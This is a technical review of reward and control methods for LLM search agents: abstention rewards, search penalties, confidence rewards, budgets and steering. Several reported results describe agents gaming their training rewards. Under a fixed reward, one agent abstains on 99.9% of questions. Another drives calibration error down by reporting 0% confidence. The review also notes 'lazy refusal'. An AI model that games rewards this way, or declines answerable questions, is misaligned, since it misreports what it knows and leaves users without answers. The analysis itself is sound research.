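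A fixed reward for abstaining, the obvious fix for guessing, can make an agent abstain on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with a reward of 0.05 for abstaining and 1 for a right answer. The agent should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%, but it ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions.

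GRPO's rescaling probably explains this. Like IKEA's 0.05 reward for searching, a tiny reward for abstaining affects training as much as a large one when no attempt at a question is right, which happens often early in training. The agent soon makes few attempts that could succeed. This also leads to call collapse, since an agent that always abstains has no reason to search.

Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by first training the model to imitate 5,000 search trajectories from a stronger model. The table shows the results of the reinforcement learning that followed, averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

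| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 on every question | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| 0.8 on every question | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Different for each question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

A fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining prevented about 2.5 wrong answers for each right answer it lost. In the last row, the reward depends on how well an ordinary agent does on the question. If that agent is right with probability *p*, abstaining earns 1 − *p*^0.2, which is 0.45 for *p* = 5% and 0.13 for *p* = 50%. The agent should therefore answer if its chance of being right is above about 25%. A further term lowers the reward when the agent abstains too often across a training batch. This version prevented nearly seven wrong answers for each right one lost. Of the exponents Zhang and colleagues report, 0.2 did best on these same test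 sets, so the advantage may be a little smaller elsewhere.

*TIAR* proposes a similar adjustment. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of attempts at the question that were right. An attempt is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so the agent should still abstain when *p* is below 50%. The adjustment changes the difference in reward between attempting and abstaining, but not the threshold.

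### A reward only when every attempt fails

BAPO, a method built by Liu and colleagues, has the agent attempt each question eight times and gives a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only if none of the eight attempts is right. It assumes that a question the agent never answers correctly is probably too hard for it.

This rule encourages the agent to guess much more than one would expect from the figure of 0.5. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of being right, and the other seven attempts all give an answer. Abstaining then earns 0.5 × (1 − *p*)⁷ on average, and answering earns *p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 15%, so the agent earns more by answering even when it has an 80% chance of being wrong.

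The condition wasn't enough to stop agents from overusing the reward for abstaining, so Liu and colleagues also limit when it applies. Early in training, they give it only when fewer than 5% of the agent's replies are "I don't know". Once accuracy on held-out questions has stopped improving for five steps, they switch it on fully. Even then, the agent earns no reward for abstaining on a question if its eight attempts give at least four different answers. They take varied answers as a sign that the agent is still exploring, although an agent guessing at random would also give varied answers.

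The ablations on a 3-billion-parameter model show how much the limits matter:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| No limit for varied answers | 43.3% | 52.0% | 20.4% |
| Neither limit | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| 0.5 for every "I don't know" | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |

A 7-billion-parameter agent trained with BAPO answered 50.5% of questions correctly on average across four multi-hop test sets, compared with 51.7% for an agent trained the same way but without a reward for abstaining. Based on the published accuracy and precision, the BAPO agent abstained on about 14% of questions and answered 36% wrong, compared with 48% wrong for the other agent. On MuSiQue, the BAPO agent still answered nearly half the questions wrong.

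To check whether the agent abstained on the right questions, Liu and colleagues gave the questions it declined to answer to the agent trained without the reward. That agent failed all five attempts on about three quarters of them but solved the rest at least once, so it had some chance of answering those.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues charged for searches, though Liu's agents could make only three. Zhang and colleagues note that models already tend towards "lazy refusal", because saying "I don't know" is easier than searching. Charging for searches would strengthen that tendency.

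### Weighing memory against search results

In *Trust Within?*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reward the agent for choosing the right source of knowledge. Their method, KbPO, came before the KbSD method described earlier and uses the same test of memory and the same four cases, each with its own recommended approach. The agent should abstain only if neither its memory nor the search results are good.

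During training, another model rates the quality of the search results, and a judge uses the agent's written summary to identify which of the four approaches it took. The agent gains a fixed bonus if it took the recommended approach and loses the same amount if it didn't. This makes abstention depend on both the model's knowledge and whether the search worked, which a test of memory alone can't do.

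Feng and colleagues' headline results are hard to interpret because of how they calculate the failure rate. They add the word overlap between answers and references to the share of questions on which the agent abstained, then subtract the total from 100%. Every abstention therefore counts as a success, even on a question the agent could easily have answered, and an agent that always abstained would have a failure rate of zero.

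At 3 billion parameters, KbPO had an average failure rate of 64.3%, compared with 72.2% for Search-R1. The failure rate is 100% minus word overlap and the share of questions on which the model abstained, so abstaining lowers it. KbPO averaged 21.6% overlap and abstained on 14.1% of questions. If Search-R1 rarely abstained, its overlap was close to 27.8%, which means it gave better answers than KbPO. On XBench, KbPO had 0.0% overlap but abstained on 45.0% of questions, so its failure rate was 55%. That is better than its 70.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its overlap was 26.7%.

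The pattern of abstentions is more encouraging. The agent abstained on only 2.8% of questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA but on about a quarter of those from MuSiQue, where it did much worse. But this shows only that it abstains more on harder test sets. We would need its precision, or a check like the one in *BAPO*, to know whether it abstains on the right questions within a test set.

In *KbSD*, Feng and colleagues criticise their earlier approach of giving the agent a bonus or penalty at the end of an attempt. This signals that the agent should have abstained, but doesn't show it how to inspect the search results, notice that they are irrelevant and conclude that it lacks an answer. Their later method therefore has the model imitate full demonstrations. For abstentions, they chose a training objective that favours covering many ways of expressing doubt over repeating one stock refusal.

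### Confident queries are not confident answers

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues use a different kind of confidence, the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in an attempt's search queries. Their method, β-GRPO, gives a reward of 1 to a right answer if this probability is above 0.4, and 0 to every other attempt.

They chose this signal after sampling five attempts per question from four 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 models. Attempts with more confident queries were more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other six. The largest gap was about six points.

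Wu and colleagues then trained one such model further, once with the ordinary outcome reward and once with β-GRPO. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 30.9% with the ordinary reward and 34.4% with β-GRPO. Under-search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, and over-search fell from 21.1% to 19.9%. The reward in the ordinary run fluctuated without clear improvement, so part of β-GRPO's lead may come from a weak baseline.

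A model trained from scratch this way didn't learn to search effectively, probably because the threshold applies only to attempts that search. An untrained model writes low-confidence queries, so many of its right answers after a search earn nothing, while a right guess without a search earns the full reward of 1. The threshold also implicitly penalizes extra searches. If each query has an 80% chance of clearing it, an attempt with three queries clears it 51% of the time.

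The probability of a query measures how predictable its wording is. In the example from Wu and colleagues, the question is which country Sul America Esporte Clube is in, and the agent copies almost the whole question into its query. Copying is easy to predict, and the attempt has a confidence of 0.99. That figure doesn't measure whether the agent knows the country or whether the search will find it. In the fragrance example, a model that credits the perfume to Beyoncé could write the query "Beyoncé birthplace" with near-certainty and get the answer Houston. A low probability can also be misleading, because a model with several good ways to phrase a query will split its probability between them.

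β-GRPO also gives the agent no reason to express doubt about its answer. Wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, as under an ordinary outcome reward, so guessing still pays. Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent's confidence in its answers matched its accuracy.

### What searching does to confidence

Searching can itself cause false confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model state their confidence in each answer. One version answered from memory, one was told in its prompt that it could search, and one was trained with Search-R1. The researchers then compared the versions' confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

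| Average stated confidence on wrong answers | From memory | Prompted to search | Trained to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |

Confidence in wrong answers fell instead when agents solved mathematics problems with a tool that runs code, from 97% to 87% on the 2024 AIME. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because code gives error messages when something is wrong, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something plausible. The agent may then become more confident just because it has searched.

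So charging for searches could reduce false confidence by reducing searches. But an agent that guesses from memory is also overconfident, since the untrained model was 86% to 88% sure of these wrong answers.

Only Xuan and colleagues seem to have compared calibration with and without a search penalty, and they didn't design the comparison to isolate the penalty's effect. The table compares plain Search-R1 training with one of their baselines, MASH, a method by Gul, Cardie and Goyal that penalises excessive searching. Calibration error (lower is better) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence.

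| Model | Natural Questions, accuracy | Calibration error | HotpotQA, accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 43.1 → 43.4% | 0.53 → 0.48 | 27.4 → 28.9% | 0.70 → 0.66 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 45.7 → 36.3% | 0.45 → 0.54 | 46.6 → 35.5% | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 61.1 → 67.0% | 0.36 → 0.31 | 54.8 → 55.6% | 0.42 → 0.42 |

With the search penalty, calibration got slightly better for the smallest model, worse for the middle one and a little better for the largest. If the agents are overconfident in every confidence band, which is likely with errors this large, their average confidence is roughly their accuracy plus the calibration error. On Natural Questions, this estimate was about 91% for the 4-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty, and 97% to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Only the smallest model became noticeably less confident, dropping from about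 96% to 91%. For the other two, calibration changed because accuracy did. An agent that loses accuracy under a search penalty will therefore probably stay just as confident, but this evidence comes from one penalty method, and the comparison doesn't include how often the agents searched.

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration" in another sense. A calibrated agent answers if and only if it has retrieved clear and sufficient evidence. Answering before then counts as overconfident, and not answering once it has the evidence counts as overcautious. This is a reasonable standard for an agent that should cite its sources. But it seems to count a correct answer from memory as an error, so an agent that learned to trust its memory because it was charged for searches would be rated overconfident even if it were never wrong.

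### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also encourage the agent to state its confidence accurately. The simplest version that Xuan and colleagues tried gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. An answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96 if right and −0.64 if wrong. The agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right.

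This reward cut the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error on Natural Questions from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Any answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, whether right or wrong, so the agent can avoid any loss by always reporting 0% confidence. Xuan and colleagues then designed a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, with extra credit for confidence in right answers and a penalty for confidence in wrong ones. With this second reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 45.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.30. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.3%, and its calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.24.

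The effect of a search price would depend on which of these rewards the agent receives. Suppose a search raises the agent's chance of being right, *p*, from 10% to 40%, and the agent states *p* honestly. The search adds 0.30 to the expected outcome reward. Under the squared-gap reward, an honest agent earns *p*² on average, so the search adds only 0.15. Under the second design, with both confidence terms weighted at 1, it earns *p* + *p*² on average, so the search adds 0.45. A flat price of 0.2 per search would stop the agent from searching under the squared-gap reward but not under the other two. Xuan and colleagues' rewards put no price on searches, so no one has tested whether an agent can learn both to search sparingly and to report its confidence honestly.

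## Can one agent keep to any search budget it is given?

A reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for each search teaches an agent one compromise between accuracy and number of searches. On Luo's accuracy curve for Search-R1, the best fixed number of searches is one at a flat penalty of 0.1 per search, two at 0.05, three at 0.02 and four at 0.005. Someone who wants a quick answer might choose 0.1, and someone checking a legal claim might choose 0.005. But the model is trained with a single penalty, and changing it means training again.

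CARE-PO gets around this by training one model to make two different tradeoffs, and the user chooses between them with a low or high effort tag. Ye and colleagues note that earlier effort settings mostly control how long a model reasons, not how many tool calls it makes. Another approach is to give the agent a search budget, a limit on search calls set before it starts. The surrounding program can enforce any limit by refusing further searches, but it is harder to get the agent to plan for the limit. An agent that plans well would use a single search to find the fact it most needs, and would use eight searches when eight would help.

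### A budget that training first shows and then hides

Sun and colleagues trained an agent called AnySearch to keep to any search budget it is given. They used GRPO for 500 steps, with questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and budgets of one to five searches.

For the first 100 training steps, a line at the start of each turn lists the searches used, the searches remaining and the total. During this period, the prompt also tells the agent to write down whether it has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile. The budget starts at five searches and drops by one every 20 steps, so the agent learns how to search while it has plenty of searches and then learns to ration them.

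For the other 400 steps, the agent no longer gets the counter or the extra instructions. The prompt gives only the total, so the agent must keep count itself. The program now draws a budget for each question, favouring those at which the agent does worst. It spreads 60% of the probability evenly over the five budgets and divides the other 40% according to how far each budget's recent accuracy is below the best. A budget of one came up in 28% to 30% of draws for most of this stage, and a budget of five in 12% or 13%.

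Accuracy at a budget of one search should always be lower than at larger budgets, because many HotpotQA questions need two facts. The rule would therefore keep sampling that budget even if the agent had learned to do as well as one search allows.

### What an unused search earns

A right answer earns 0.5, and following the required format earns 0.15. Very long outputs lose up to 0.05. A right answer after *m* searches under a budget of *B* also earns an efficiency bonus:

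$$0.3\,g \times \frac{B-m}{B} \times \left(1-\frac{m-m_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}}\right)$$

Here *g* is the share of attempts in the group that got the right answer, and *m*min and *m*max are the fewest and most searches among those correct attempts. If *m*min equals *m*max, the last factor is 1.

The table applies this to the fragrance question with a budget of five, assuming attempt B stops after four searches. Half the attempts are right, so the bonus can't exceed 0.15.

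| Attempt | Searches | Answer | Budget unused | Last factor | Bonus | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Right | 0.8 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.77 | +1.20 |
| B | 4 | Right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | +0.78 |
| C | 2 | Wrong | | | 0 | 0.15 | −0.99 |
| D | 0 | Wrong | | | 0 | 0.15 | −0.99 |

Sun and colleagues increase the weight on efficiency with the group's accuracy because they want the agent to put accuracy first on hard questions and efficiency first on easy ones. The weight would be 0.06 if one in five attempts were right and 0.30 if all were. It can matter only in groups that mix right and wrong answers, because GRPO's rescaling cancels it when every attempt is right.

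Because of the last factor, the correct attempt with the most searches gets no bonus, however much of its budget it saved. If B had stopped after two searches, it would still have earned 0.65.

The bonus also strongly favours memory when the budget is small. With a budget of one, a single search uses the whole budget and earns no bonus, while a right answer from memory earns up to 0.3 extra. If a search always finds the answer and the rest of the group is right, answering from memory is the better choice once it has more than a 62.5% chance of being right. Under OTC-PO, the equivalent threshold was about 87%.

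### More budget, but not more searching

With a budget of five searches, the 7-billion-parameter AnySearch agent averaged 43.1% exact match over the seven usual test sets. The best baseline, StepSearch, averaged 40.3%, and Search-R1 averaged 39.7%. With two other starting models, of 8 and 4 billion parameters, AnySearch led by 2.4 points. The baselines were given a budget in the prompt but had not been trained with one. Jin and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model also averaged 43.1% on these test sets, so AnySearch's lead depends partly on how well the baselines were rerun.

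Sun and colleagues also tested budgets of six to eight, which the agent had never seen. On Bamboogle, its accuracy rose from about 0.40 at a budget of five to about 0.42 at eight, a gain of two or three questions, while Search-R1 levelled off at about 0.37.

They take the rising curve as evidence that the agent searches in proportion to its budget, but their efficiency figures suggest that it doesn't. They report correct answers per search, so dividing accuracy by that ratio gives the average number of searches. The table shows this average for the 7-billion-parameter agents on HotpotQA.

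| Budget | AnySearch, accuracy | AnySearch, searches | Search-R1, accuracy | Search-R1, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.6% | 1.27 | 36.5% | 1.51 |
| 5 | 39.5% | 1.17 | 37.2% | 1.73 |
| 6 | 39.8% | 1.12 | 37.5% | 1.77 |

AnySearch made slightly fewer searches as its budget grew, so extra searching can't explain why its accuracy rose. Its average stayed between 1.06 and 1.27 searches at these budgets for all three models on all four multi-hop test sets, even on MuSiQue, where questions need two to four steps. This is consistent with the reward, which gives credit for unused searches at every budget and never for using a larger budget.

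In the paper's worked examples, the agent uses four of six searches on one question and two of three on another, but it never answers the same question under two budgets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 8-billion-parameter AnySearch agent retrieved more text per question than Search-R1 (784 tokens against 732), which doesn't quite fit with the 28% fewer searches that the efficiency figures imply. If the efficiency figures are right, AnySearch uses few searches and stays well inside most budgets, and there is little evidence that it can carry out a longer investigation on request.

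### What the efficiency weight does

Sun and colleagues tested different values of the weight on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is again accuracy divided by right answers per search.

| Weight on efficiency | Accuracy | Right answers per search | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with group accuracy, up to 0.3 | 37.5% | 0.342 | 1.10 |
| Always 0.3 | 35.4% | 0.328 | 1.08 |
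| Always 0.15 | 36.6% | 0.334 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 34.8% | 0.226 | 1.54 |

In the paper's own table, fixing the weight at its maximum lowers the number of right answers per search, although the text describes an increase. The number of searches hardly changed across the first three rows, so the adaptive weight seems to have improved accuracy without making the agent search less.

The agent with no efficiency reward searched most and was the least accurate. Of about 12,600 questions, AnySearch got 417 right that this agent got wrong, and got 77 wrong that this agent got right. AnySearch stopped with searches left on only 41 of those 77, which suggests that stopping early did little harm. Still, 77 questions, or about 0.6%, is surprisingly few for two separately trained agents. When Wang and colleagues' OTC-PO agent is compared with Search-R1 on Natural Questions, each is the only one of the two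 to answer correctly on more than 6% of the questions.

Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of the counter. An agent that had it throughout training and then lost it did worse, especially at small budgets, and one that never had it did worst of all the trained versions. Giving the counter back to the fully trained AnySearch agent made no difference. They conclude that the agent has learned to track its own budget, although an agent that makes only one or two searches has little to track.

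### Is it enough to state the budget?

A simpler method is to show the model its remaining budget as it works, without changing the model itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on large commercial models from 2025 in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. Their main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 web-browsing questions that need persistent searching. The agents had a search tool and a page reader, each with its own limit. The plain agent worked under these limits without seeing how much was left. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

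| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With counter | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

The plain agent used about 14 of the 100 searches it was allowed. It stopped because it had an answer it thought good enough or because it was stuck. With the counter and a short guide to using its budget, an agent limited to 10 calls per tool matched the plain agent's accuracy at 31% lower cost. At a limit of 100, the counter raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%, and accuracy kept rising at higher limits, while the plain agent's levelled off. The two-point gain is not much larger than the spread between runs, which was about 1.2 points for each agent. The plain agent also gained two points when its limit rose from 30 to 100, though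 it made only half a search more on average.

BATS, Liu and colleagues' full method, adds a written plan and a check on each proposed answer. The check decides whether to accept the answer, keep following the same lead or switch to another. BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, 12 points above the plain agent. A version that stopped at its first verified answer scored 18.7%, so about half of the gain came from using the rest of the budget for new attempts and having a model pick the best answer.

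The same approach did badly with small models. In Sun and colleagues' tests, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model using BATS averaged 22.7%, compared with 39.7% for Search-R1. A model can know how many searches are left and still write poor queries. Stating a budget therefore seems to help models that already search well, and even they need prompting to use all of a large budget.

### Control from outside the model

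A program can also decide what the agent does next. In Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), *Spend Less, Reason Better*, the model builds a tree of partial attempts and, after each step, estimates how much progress that step made. The program then picks a partial attempt to extend, with probability proportional to the attempt's value raised to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of the budget left. If two partial attempts have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the better one has a 67% chance of being chosen when the full budget is left and a 94% chance when a quarter is left.

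With five calls, this method got 33.8% of questions right on average over four multi-hop test sets, using the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B. Majority voting over independent attempts got 33.4% with 20 calls. At ten calls, a tree that grew at random scored 21.5%, below the 26.8% for majority voting. Adding the progress estimates raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and letting the remaining budget guide the choice raised it to 38.8%. But the method usually uses its whole budget even when it already has an answer, so it would use 20 calls on an easy question if the user allowed 20.

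*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the program choose between searching, splitting the question into parts and answering. A fixed formula scores each option by taking its expected progress, subtracting a penalty that depends on the remaining budget, and dividing by how much of the budget it would use. The budgets were tight, at one to three calls and 100 to 500 output tokens, and any attempt that went over counted as a failure.

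With a 32-billion-parameter model, the controller had the best word overlap with the reference answers in 7 of 16 combinations of test set and budget, and tied for best in two more. BATS often did better than the controller at the larger budgets. Results with a 122-billion-parameter model were mixed. A larger budget didn't always help the controller. On Bamboogle, its overlap rose from 0.46 with one call to 0.60 with two, then fell to 0.56 with three.

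Removing any one of the formula's four parts eliminated most or all of the controller's lead over the tree search. Exact-match accuracy was 44% with all four parts, 32% to 35% with any one removed, and 33% for the tree search. The weights in the formula are fixed, so they may need retuning for each new model.

### Turning the call rate up or down inside the model

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, change the model's internal activity while it runs. They gave a model a few thousand questions and sorted them by how likely the model was to begin its response with a tool call. They averaged its activity over the questions where a tool call was most likely, and subtracted the average over those where it was least likely. Adding a multiple of this difference at one layer makes tool calls more common, and subtracting it makes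 them rarer.

In a 4-billion-parameter model, adding the difference at double strength raised the share of questions with a tool call from 7% to 82%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. On 200 PopQA questions about very obscure subjects, accuracy rose from 29% without searching to 56% at about 1.1 searches per question. That is about 25 points per search, far more than a price of 0.1 would require. These questions favoured searching, though, because the model didn't know the answer to most of them. On PopQA questions about subjects of varying popularity, steering added calls mainly for the obscure subjects, which is better evidence that it doesn't just add calls at random.

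Steering makes an agent more or less likely to search, but it can't guarantee that the agent will stay within a limit, such as three searches. It also doesn't improve the queries. When steered strongly, some models wrote malformed calls or called tools that didn't exist. In models that reason before acting, the method worked only when the researchers bypassed the reasoning. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) uses a separate adjustment for each tool and applies it only at the heading that opens each of the agent's turns, which would allow finer control.

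### Do lessons from short questions carry over?

Sun and colleagues tested budgets of up to eight searches, but on the long research questions in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, even the agent that searched least made a median of 14. Between 77% and 94% of the searches in that paper added no new evidence, even counting any pages the agent opened afterwards. Wrong attempts were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones.

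Agents waste searches on short and long questions for different reasons. On short questions, they often search for things they know or have already found. On long ones, in 48% to 64% of wrong attempts, the agent never found a document containing the answer and kept searching because it still had no useful evidence. A price per search would end these attempts sooner and save money, but it wouldn't make them succeed. Answering from memory would also help little, because agents that missed the key evidence were almost never right.

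A hard limit on searches looks fairly safe. The paper estimates that stopping every attempt after 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's right answers, and stopping after 40 would keep at least 97% for each agent. These figures are upper bounds because they count a right answer as kept if the agent had found its first decisive document by the cutoff, though the questions have 2.9 such documents on average. They also assume the agent would still have given the same answer.

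In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute a much smaller share of failures to missing evidence. They had experts mark the decisive error in 1,243 failed long searches by eight agents. 22.8% of the failures came from evidence the agent never looked for. More often, the agent settled on the wrong candidate or ignored one of the question's conditions. In a quarter of the failures, the right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text. On average, the agents made 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error, and 45.4% of all calls came after it.

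The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. *Diagnosing Search Behavior* checks whether a decisive document ever turned up, and by that test missing evidence accounts for 52% to 64% of errors in five of its six agents. Liang and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake and kept only failures that an expert could explain from the record, which probably excluded many searches that found nothing useful.

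They also found that agents that made more calls had a smaller share of failures from missing evidence and a larger share from mishandling the evidence they found. This suggests that extra searches give an agent more material to mishandle. The comparison covers only the causes of failures, so it doesn't show whether a larger budget changes the total number.

The kind of task also matters. In *Explore Before Committing* (2026), about 78% of failed attempts on BrowseComp failed because the agent didn't find a reliable direction for the search. On GAIA the figure was only about 6%, and most errors happened when the agent put its evidence together. CARE-PO's savings on GAIA may therefore not carry over to BrowseComp, where a charge for searching would fall mainly on agents that are still looking for a direction.
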